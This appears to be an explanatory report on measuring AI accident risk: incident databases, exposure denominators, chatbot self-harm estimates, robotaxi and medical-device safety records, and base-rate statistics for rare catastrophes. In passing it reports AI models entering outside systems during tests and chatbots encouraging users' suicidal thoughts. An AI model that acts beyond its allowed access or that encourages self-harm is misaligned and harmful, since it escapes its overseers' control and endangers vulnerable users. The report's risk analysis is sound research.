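Harm from chemicals and AI systems can take a long time to appear. Melnick and colleagues write that a cancer may become evident as much as 30 years after the first exposure. Animal tests shorten the wait because rats and mice live for only about two and a half years, but simulated conversations don't shorten it for AI developers. The history of slow-acting chemicals, like that of social programs, is little help in estimating the risk of AI accidents that cause immediate harm.

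Only some AI systems are hard to recall in the way chemicals are. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has let people download the model, copies will remain in use after the company discovers a fault, much as a persistent chemical remains in soil and recycled goods after manufacturers stop making it.

Rodent tests also resemble the stress tests in which researchers try to make an AI system misbehave. Both use extreme conditions to find dangers that a small test under ordinary conditions would miss. If a model gives dangerous advice after 10,000 hostile prompts, the failure is possible, but ordinary users may almost never trigger it. To estimate how often they will, researchers must also test the model at realistic levels of use, with enough conversations to detect a rare failure.

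## What AI's own accident record shows

Forecasters can use AI's own accident record as well as the records of drugs, social programs and chemicals. Most of the public record is in two databases: the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both collect cases mainly from the news, and neither counts the uses of AI in which nothing went wrong.

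### How the databases collect cases

Contributors send news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether they describe an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They usually leave out service outages, failed laboratory tests and general criticism of a product.

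*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions the database had received. The record therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

The OECD's monitor is almost fully automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could), and unrelated news.

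This method collects many more entries. At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database had reached number 1,618 at the end of July. But many of the OECD's entries describe no harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 37% were hazards rather than incidents. Entries for December 1 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, and a plan to launch an AI data center into orbit.

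The monitor also counts some events more than once. If an article appears more than four days after the event, the software is likely to treat it as a new event, so one death and the lawsuit that follows can be counted as several incidents.

Both databases include deliberate misuse, which is not an AI accident. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton sorts the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Scams, political influence operations and sexual images, which are mostly deliberate, account for 64 of them (43%). The groups closest to accidents are smaller, with 18 entries on robotaxis and other physical systems and 19 on errors in legal filings and other formal records. Counting every entry as an accident therefore greatly overstates the number of accidents on record.

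### What the news leaves out

The total also greatly undercounts harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass to reach a database. Someone has to notice it, recognize that AI contributed, record it, and get the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. If a harm had a 70% chance of passing each stage, about 12% of harms would pass all six.

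Some harms pass these stages much more easily than others. A driverless car that kills someone will probably reach the news and a regulator. A credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never reach either, because the harm is spread thinly and no victim can afford to pursue it. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented.

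The count also depends on where the editors look. After reading about fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backward in time. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search made the record more complete, but it also made Kosovo look unusually dangerous compared with countries nobody had searched.

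### Why the count is rising

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The count for 2023 was 149, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. All these figures can change because editors keep adding older cases.

The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

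recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × recording probability.

The count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Very different changes in the other three quantities could explain this.

| Use of AI | Chance that a harm is recorded | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Unchanged | Up 55% | Unchanged |
| Up 55% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tripled | Unchanged | Down 48% |
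| Tripled | Halved | Up 4% |

Williams and Scurrell may be right that the rising counts signal a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the ability to make AI safe, but the counts don't establish it. If the use of AI tripled and recording stayed the same, AI became about half as dangerous per use even though the count went up.

Other measures look less alarming. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that more coverage of AI explains part of the rise, although the number of news stories is a poor measure of how much people use AI. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 8% of organizations had experienced AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Such a survey has a denominator because it includes organizations where nothing went wrong, but it misses incidents that organizations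 failed to notice or did not want to admit.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell whether AI is becoming more harmful or just more widely used. They begin with a monitoring question, which has to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. "Is AI dangerous for teenagers?" is too broad, but it could be narrowed to "Among American teenagers who use AI companions, how many injure themselves on a chatbot's advice per year?"

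The analyst then makes separate estimates of harm and exposure for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as a register of crashes. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are missing too, asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases supply only a lower limit on harm.

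Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and checks how this rate and the exposure have changed. Together, the two changes form one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

Comparing two periods can show the trend even when a database misses most harms. If it records 5% of harms in both years, the total is 20 times too low, but the trend is correct. The trend is no longer reliable if the share recorded changes, for instance because journalists become more interested in a subject. The method also gives only a direction, so a "mitigating" harm can still be enormous and still be growing.

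### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to conversations in which Americans ask a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
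| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that the danger had grown sixfold. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, and the harm per conversation fell by nearly half. (The paper prints this last ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. It should be 1.7/3.)

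The database entries are a weak guide even to the number of victims. Of the 12 entries for 2025, only six describe individual people, while three describe safety tests and three describe general patterns. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories.

The estimates of millions of conversations are based mostly on data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to the American users of all chatbots, and estimated that there were 34 million of these users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly about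 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on those three percentages. Halving the number of users would not change the 60% for 2024, because it would halve both harm and exposure. If OpenAI's tests exaggerate the improvement, the result does too.

The estimate also assumes that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had 60% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots still responded badly 60% of the time, the harmful share would be 44% instead of 33%, or 5.3 million conversations. Harm per conversation would then have fallen by only about a quarter. This assumption matters particularly for teenagers, since many of them use companion apps that agree with users instead of challenging them.

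The level of harm is even less certain than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, and they may do better on ordinary ones, so the 4 million figure could be much too high. Most of the bad responses presumably did not lead to an injury, but nobody knows what share did.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation classed the trend as mitigating in 58.6% of cases, escalating in 9.8% and unclassifiable in 31.6%. These percentages depend on the rough error factors they assumed. The simulation also overstates uncertainty about the trend by treating errors in harm and exposure as independent, since a wrong user count would affect both equally and cancel out. But it understates uncertainty by making no separate allowance for the chance that OpenAI's results don't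 apply to other companies.

### Driverless cars

In most areas of AI, nobody publishes how often systems are used. Driverless cars are the main exception, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, because companies record the miles driven and American regulators require crash reports.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has the longest record. The company analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the finding in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

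The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends on which drivers its cars are compared with. Suppose average drivers have 100 injury crashes over the distance in which Waymo's cars have 18. If sober, attentive drivers would have only 50, the advantage falls from 82% to 64%. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including the drunk ones, while a careful driver deciding whether to take one should compare it with sober, attentive drivers.

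The choice of roads matters too. If the human figure came from streets where people crash 1.5 times as often as they do on Waymo's routes, the true advantage would be 73%. Comparing robotaxis in city traffic with people driving on all roads would instead understate Waymo's advantage, because freeways generally have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets. Still, the human figure would have to be more than five times too high to erase the advantage, so the general conclusion is fairly safe.

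The inference is less reliable for deaths, which are much rarer. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three in 270 million miles. Self-driving cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

An injury rate also leaves out other kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database has entries on Waymo cars that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, drove onto light-rail tracks, and entered closed construction zones. None of these would count as an injury crash unless someone was hurt in a collision.

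### AI medical devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has cleared, so researchers can count the devices that caused no known trouble. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 of these devices against the agency's recall records and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

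Some devices were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. As a share of devices rather than recalls, and after allowing for how long each device had been on the market, Lee and colleagues found that 3.4% had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. The 6.3% figure is too low as a long-term rate because many of the devices were still new.

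The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical testing, and 5.9 times as high for those from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use.

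A recall rate can miss a lot of harm. Software companies fix most faults through updates, and Lee and colleagues could not count such updates unless they were labeled as recalls. A device that gives slightly worse advice for some patients may never prompt a recall, especially if nobody is checking. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for monitoring after they are in use.

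However, a company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, and the remedy is often a repair. The 6.3% is therefore not directly comparable to the 1.4% of new drugs withdrawn for safety.

### Three denominators in one hospital

Estimating a patient's risk from being treated with a device requires a rate per use, not just a count of devices. Santoro describes three ways to define a use in a hospital. The narrowest is a single output from the AI, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. A broader one is a decision in which a doctor responds to the AI's recommendation. The broadest is a patient's whole visit or stay, if any AI system was active during it.

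Suppose a hospital has 10,000 stays in a year, with 30,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million AI outputs, and 20 patients suffer harm. The harm rate is one per 500 stays, one per 1,500 decisions, or one per 100,000 outputs. All three rates are accurate, so a company selling the system could advertise the lowest and a lawyer suing the hospital could quote the highest.

For a doctor deciding whether to rely on the AI, the rate per decision is probably the most useful, but most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Better logging could solve this, although Santoro notes that showing whether the AI caused the harm would still require a controlled comparison with care without AI.

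Hiring has a similar problem. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest American companies use software to track job applicants. But employers don't have to disclose how many decisions AI influences, so documented cases of discrimination can't be turned into a rate.

### What companies have to report

AI companies have many of the missing figures but also a strong reason not to write down the harms. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, explains that a frank account of what went wrong could become evidence against the company in court. When AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests, the public depended largely on the companies' own reviews to learn what had happened.

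The law requires only some of this information. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a few leading AI developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. In April 2026, Santoro gave August as the starting date for the act's incident reporting rules. A New York law similar to California's takes effect in January 2027.

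Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that specifically required reports of AI incidents as of May 2026. Older rules, including the American ones on driverless car crashes, still apply to particular products. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, to define AI incidents and prepare for federal reporting.

These laws will probably do little to improve public estimates of accident risk. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure, and the European authorities that receive reports have no duty to combine or publish them. The reporting thresholds also exclude most ordinary harm, so a chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly bad medical advice might never trigger a report.

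## Turning past rates into an estimate for AI

To apply a past rate to AI, a forecaster needs a precise question, such as "For what share of newly deployed AI systems will someone discover serious unintended harm within ten years?" Because only discovered harm counts, the answer depends on how closely people look as well as on how dangerous the systems are.

The table lists rates for several classes of past cases. Four of the rates come from *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which followed 28,556 devices that entered the American market from 2008 to 2017. Most were moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, which the FDA clears if they are similar enough to a device already on sale. The rest were high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, which generally need a clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled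 Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices and marked 4 as having recalls that involved harm to patients.

| Class | What counts as harm | Denominator | Time covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American drugs | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | 222 drugs | 10 years | 30.8% |
| New American drugs | Withdrawal for safety | 222 drugs | Median of 11.7 years | 1.4% |
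| Medical treatments | Statistically significant harm | 577 treatments with figures on harm | Length of the studies | 22% |
| Medical treatments | Statistically significant harm | All 1,567 treatments | Length of the studies | 8.1% |
| High-risk devices | Any recall | 310 devices | 9 years | 32.0% |
| High-risk devices | Most serious kind of recall | 310 devices | 9 years | 5.8% |
| Moderate-risk devices | Any recall | 28,246 devices | 9 years | 12.6% |
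| Moderate-risk devices | Most serious kind of recall | 28,246 devices | 9 years | 0.9% |
| AI medical devices | Any recall | 950 devices | Varies, often short | 6.3% |
| AI medical devices | Recall involving harm to patients | 691 devices | Varies, often short | 0.6% |
| Crime prevention programs | Significant rise in offending | 645 estimates | Usually 6 to 12 months | 3.4% |
| Chemicals tested without suspicion | Cancer in at least one group of rodents | 133 chemicals | Usually 2 years | 20% |
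| Chemicals tested without suspicion | Cancer in both rats and mice | 133 chemicals | Usually 2 years | 6.8% |

The highest rate for each class ranges from 3.4% for crime prevention to 32% for high-risk devices, a factor of about nine. Changing only the definition of harm has a similar effect, shifting the rate by a factor of 22 for drugs, 14 for moderate-risk devices, and between 5 and 6 for high-risk devices.

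A comparison of two classes is therefore fair only if both use the same definition. Drugs look only about 1.5 times as dangerous as moderate-risk devices if we compare drug withdrawals with the most serious device recalls, but 34 times as dangerous if we compare the 30.8% for drugs with the 0.9% for devices. The first comparison is fairer, although withdrawals and serious recalls are not a perfect match.

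Rates with matching definitions can still mislead if the follow-up differs. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a recall rate of 11.4% for 45,182 devices from other specialties that the FDA cleared by the moderate-risk route from 2008 to 2023. The rate for AI devices, 6.3%, is little more than half that, but the gap doesn't show that AI devices are safer, because the AI figure reflects shorter follow-up and misses many software fixes.

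None of these rates is exactly the one in question. The closest evidence is that the FDA received reports of 30 injuries and one death involving Lin's 691 devices. These could all concern a single device or as many as 31, so between 0.1% and 4.5% of the devices had a reported injury or death. The reports don't prove that the devices were at fault, and other injuries probably went unreported.

### One system with 300 million users

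All the rates in the table are shares of interventions, not rates per person exposed or per year. For example, 30.8% of drugs had a safety event within ten years, which would be about 3.6% a year if the risk were constant. The difference between counting interventions and counting people matters most for AI, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is still one intervention.

To convert one rate into the other, we need to know how many people use each intervention and how often a harmful one injures them. Suppose that 5% of new drugs are harmful, that each harmful drug seriously injures one user in 10,000 per year, and that every drug has 100,000 users. Out of 100 drugs, 5 are harmful, and each of those 5 injures 10 people a year. That makes 50 injuries a year among 10 million users, or one per 200,000 users.

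If we apply this rate to a chatbot with 300 million users, we get an average of 1,500 injuries a year, or 15,000 in ten years. But if the chatbot, like a drug, has a 5% chance of being harmful, there is a 95% chance that it injures nobody in those ten years and a 5% chance that it injures 300,000 people, assuming that nobody fixes it. Three thousand drugs with 100,000 users each would have the same average, but the actual number of injuries would usually be close to 15,000. The average is therefore a much better guide to the total harm from many drugs than to the harm from one chatbot.

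The number of users also affects whether a system counts as harmful. At a rate of one injury per 10 million users per year, a drug with 100,000 users has about a 10% chance of injuring anyone in ten years, while a chatbot with 300 million users would injure about 300 people in that time. If one injury is enough to count, nearly every popular AI system would be classed as harmful, even if it is as safe for each user as the drug. A better threshold would be a rate, such as one serious injury per 100,000 users per year.

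That threshold requires a count of users, which is often missing. *How safe are new drugs?* notes that there are no public data on how many Canadians took each drug before it was withdrawn. For deepfake software, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates use from the number of people who have starred the main projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are a weak substitute for a count of users, because people can star a project they never use, and many users may not star it.

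Forecasters also have to decide what counts as one intervention. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 high-risk devices and found that about 6% had the most serious kind of recall within nine years. An earlier study had reported 0.45%, but it counted nearly 6,000 devices, probably because it treated each approved modification as a new device. An AI company could lower its apparent harm rate in the same way by counting every update as a new system. Incident counts can also overstate the number of harmful systems. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, warns that one product can generate many incidents.

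### Adjusting a borrowed rate

A rate borrowed from drugs needs adjusting for how the AI system differs from a drug. The table lists six possible differences. Several have different effects on how much harm occurs and how much people discover.

| How the AI system differs | Effect on actual harm | Effect on harm discovered within ten years | Basis for the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less testing before release | More | More | Data on drugs and AI devices |
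| Faster spread | Same risk per user, more people injured | More | Arithmetic |
| Identical copies that fail together | Same average, larger accidents | Same average, more clustered | Mostly judgment |
| Easier withdrawal | Less | Little change | Mostly judgment |
| Longer delay before harm shows | More, because use continues | Less | Data on drugs |
| Weaker monitoring | More, because use continues | Less | Data on drugs |

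The evidence is best for testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect recalls, such as product type. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software.

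Ren and colleagues therefore built a model that allowed for such differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, a ratio of only 1.3. Both estimates are very uncertain. The ratio may also be too low, because the model adjusted for problems that emerged after release, and poor testing could have caused some of them. A factor between 1.3 and 3 seems reasonable for medical devices, but applying it to chatbots is a guess.

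A simple comparison of tested and untested products can even make testing look harmful. In Dubin's data, high-risk devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of moderate-risk ones, even though the high-risk devices were the ones that generally needed clinical trials. Regulators require trials for the devices that could do the most damage, so the trials presumably did not make these devices dangerous. AI companies may likewise do their most thorough testing on the systems that worry them most.

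When a product spreads quickly, more people are exposed before anyone finds a fault. For drugs withdrawn by Canadian regulators or companies, the median time to withdrawal was 1,271 days, about three and a half years. An AI system could reach most of its users much sooner than that. More users also make a rare harm easier to discover, which raises the share of systems with a known harm after ten years.

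When many products run copies of the same AI model, their accidents tend to happen together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of AI models. A defect in one provider's model could therefore affect products from thousands of companies on the same day. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in the subject, but the concern does not depend on the exact percentage. Even if the average harm rate stays the same, shared defects can produce many quiet years and a few terrible ones.

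An AI system that is easy to withdraw should cause less harm, but the company first has to decide to withdraw it. Half of the 22 drugs withdrawn in Canada had already received a serious safety warning, and those drugs stayed on sale for a median of 329 days after the warning. Of the 182 recalls of AI medical devices that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. How much to lower the risk estimate for an AI system because it is easy to withdraw is therefore mostly a matter of judgment.

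Some harms take more than ten years to discover. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* studied drugs that were launched after 1960 and later withdrawn in at least one country because of side effects. The median time from launch to first withdrawal was 10 years, so following each drug for ten years after launch would have missed about half of these withdrawals. AI devices appear to be recalled much sooner, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall in Ren's data, but many of those devices were too new to have had a late recall. Slow harms from AI may not lead to official action. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that growing dependence on a chatbot, for example, rarely produces a single event that someone can report.

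The quality of monitoring can change a rate even when the products are identical. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared how four national regulators treated the same 185 new drugs. The French regulator issued safety communications for 50 of them, the British for 45, the Dutch for 44 and the Spanish for 21. A harm rate estimated from the Spanish data would be less than half the rate estimated from the French data. The gap could be wider for AI systems that no regulator monitors.

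These adjustments can partly cancel out. Suppose the borrowed rate is 5%, measured under good monitoring. If less testing multiplies it by between 1.3 and 3, good monitoring would find harm in 6.5% to 15% of the AI systems. But if monitoring of AI falls short of that standard by as much as Spain's fell short of France's, people would discover harm in only about 3% to 6%. That is close to the original 5%, even though the systems would be up to three times as dangerous. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but a company that tests carelessly may also monitor carelessly.

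### Adding AI's own data

A borrowed rate is only a starting point, and AI data should gradually replace it. The beta-binomial rule, a standard way to do this, is the general form of the earlier calculation that combined all medical devices with eight X-ray programs. If the forecaster counts the borrowed rate as a + b imaginary cases, of which a were harmful, and k of n real AI systems then do harm, the new estimate is

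(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The rule is named after the two distributions it uses. A beta distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the harm rate, and a binomial distribution describes how many of the n systems will do harm at any given rate. After the new data, a beta distribution still describes the uncertainty, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The rule assumes that the systems are independent and share an underlying harm rate.

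Two forecasters might each give their borrowed rate the weight of 20 cases. One borrows from a class with a 5% harm rate (1 harmful case and 19 harmless ones), and the other from a class with a 30% rate (6 harmful and 14 harmless). They then see either a small set of AI systems with no harms or a set as large as Lee's, where recalls count as harms.

| AI data | Estimate starting from 5% | Estimate starting from 30% |
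|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% |
| 0 harms in 10 systems | 3.3% | 20% |
| 60 harms in 950 systems | 6.3% | 6.8% |

With 950 systems, the choice of reference class hardly matters, because the borrowed rate has 2% of the weight (20 out of 970). With 10 systems, the borrowed rate has two thirds of the weight, and the second forecaster's estimate is six times the first's. The forecasters would need about 480 systems to bring their estimates within one percentage point of each other, however many of those systems did harm.

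The choice of class therefore matters most for new kinds of AI, such as agents that act on their own, where few comparable systems have known outcomes. Suppose a company plans to release ten more agents after the first ten did no harm. The first forecaster would put the chance that at least one of the new agents does harm at about 26%, and the second would put it at about 85%. The 950 medical devices are weak evidence about which forecaster is right, because most of them analyze medical images and do not act on their own.

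If both forecasters had given their borrowed rates the weight of 200 cases instead of 20, their estimates would still differ after 950 systems, at 6.1% and 10.4%. The borrowed rate and the AI data also need to count the same kind of event. If a forecaster started from the 30.8% of drugs with any safety event and then added Lin's 4 AI devices with harmful recalls, the estimate would fall mainly because the definition had changed.

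Ten harmless systems may also count as fewer than ten cases. Suppose they have been in use for only six months, and only a tenth of the harms that will appear within ten years appear that early. They would then provide about as much evidence as one system with a full ten-year record, and the two estimates would be 4.8% and 28.6%, close to their starting values.

Products that share a model are worth less too. If n products have a correlation of r between their outcomes, they provide about as much information as

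n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent products. With a correlation of only 0.05, 300 products built on the same model are worth about 19.

### Using several classes at once

A forecaster who can't decide between the two classes can use both. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being the better guide, so that the starting estimate is 17.5%. If ten systems then prove harmless, that is evidence about which class is the better guide, so the 50% weights need to change along with the two estimates. Averaging the new estimates, 3.3% and 20%, with equal weights gives 11.7%, but leaves out that evidence.

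The chance of seeing no harm in ten systems was about 66% for the forecaster who started from 5%, but only about 6% for the one who started from 30%. The result was about 11 times as likely under the first class, so the chance that this class is the better guide rises from 50% to 92%. The combined estimate is

0.92 × 3.3% + 0.08 × 20% = 4.7%.

Even a little AI data can therefore help a forecaster choose between classes that lead to very different predictions. The data can't help if all the classes are wrong in the same way, for instance because none of them includes anything that acts on its own. If the ten systems seemed harmless only because they were too new for their harms to appear, the calculation would also lead the forecaster to trust the lower rate too soon.

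### Learning from failures that did no harm

Waiting for accidents is a slow way to collect data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. If an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 1,000, and one such error in 500 injures someone, the risk is one injury per 500,000 tasks. Developers can estimate the error rate from a few thousand test tasks, if those tasks resemble real use, and by logging near misses, such as a wrong payment that a person stops in time. The chance that an error injures someone depends on how people and other safeguards respond, and may remain a guess for a long time.

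Trout and colleagues similarly want insurers to base prices partly on how AI agents perform in tests. They point out that by the 1970s insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little accident data, and they give some of the credit to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. This is encouraging, but AI agents change much faster than nuclear plants. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, while insurance claims can take a year or more to become useful data. After a year, agents could be completing tasks eight times as long, and the claims data would come from systems much less capable than the ones the insurer has to price.

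## Accidents larger than any on record

Even up-to-date insurance claims are little help in estimating the risk of an accident larger than any insurer has paid for, because small and large accidents often have different causes. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes but much weaker evidence about a faulty software update that reaches every car at once. The relevant exposure for that risk is the number of updates, which may be only a few dozen.

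### Fifty trials and no disaster

Suppose a company has sent 50 major updates to its cars and none has caused a disaster. The observed rate is zero, but the risk may not be. If each update has a chance p of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of no disaster in n updates is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher p, such a clean record would be even less likely. For all but the smallest n, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 50 updates, the rule gives 6%, and the exact limit is 5.8%.

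The rule of three shows how high the risk could plausibly be. For a single estimate, a forecaster can use the beta-binomial rule, starting with half an imaginary harmful case and half an imaginary harmless one. This starting point is called the Jeffreys prior, after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. With no events in n trials, the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1),

or 0.98% for 50 updates.

That figure depends heavily on the starting point. A forecaster who began with one harmful case in 1,000 would estimate 1/1,050, or about 0.1%, after the same 50 updates. The data can't show which forecaster is right. The chance of 50 updates without a disaster is 61% if the true risk is 1%, and almost 100% if it is one in a million, so the clean record favors the lower risk by less than 2 to 1. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 updates without a disaster. Both formulas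 also assume that the next update will be like the earlier ones, which may be false if that update makes the system much more capable.

### When the largest accidents dominate the average

Accident size is harder to estimate if its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large accidents cause much of the total harm. The table gives an invented example.

| Deaths in the accident | Share of accidents | Contribution to the average |
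|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| All | 100% | 4.6 |

The true average is 4.6 deaths per accident. A record of 100 accidents has about a 90% chance of containing none that killed 1,000 people or more, and such records average about 2.7 deaths per accident, which is 40% too low. If the record includes an accident that killed 1,000, the average rises to about 13, which is far too high. Waiting for more data helps only slowly, since it would take about 7,000 accidents to have an even chance of seeing one that killed 10,000.

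Historical catastrophes seem to follow a similar pattern. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a frequency of about 2% a year. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as common, at 0.2% a year. If events ten times as deadly are always ten times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds about as many deaths on average as the one before.

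The count of past catastrophes is uncertain. Recorded catastrophes became more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably in part because people kept better records. The recorded frequency has fallen since about 1960.

All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt points out that people have introduced many new technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale, which is a reason to expect the same of AI. But he thinks AI shares some features with past causes of catastrophe, because it can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and many copies could coordinate, as an army does. From the historical rate, he puts the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity at about 5% over 25 years, and he adds another 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgment.

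Extending the pattern one more step would give a rate of about 0.02% a year for an event that kills everyone, or 1% over 50 years. The historical data give little support for this step. Killing the last isolated survivors may be much harder than killing the first 10% of the population, so the chance of killing everyone could be much lower than the pattern implies. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* similarly disputes the common intuition that a precedent for a rare disaster implies at least a 1% chance of one that is orders of magnitude larger.

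### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

No historical record can contain a catastrophe that left nobody to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist.)

Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with people, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

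If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the one that survivors see by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

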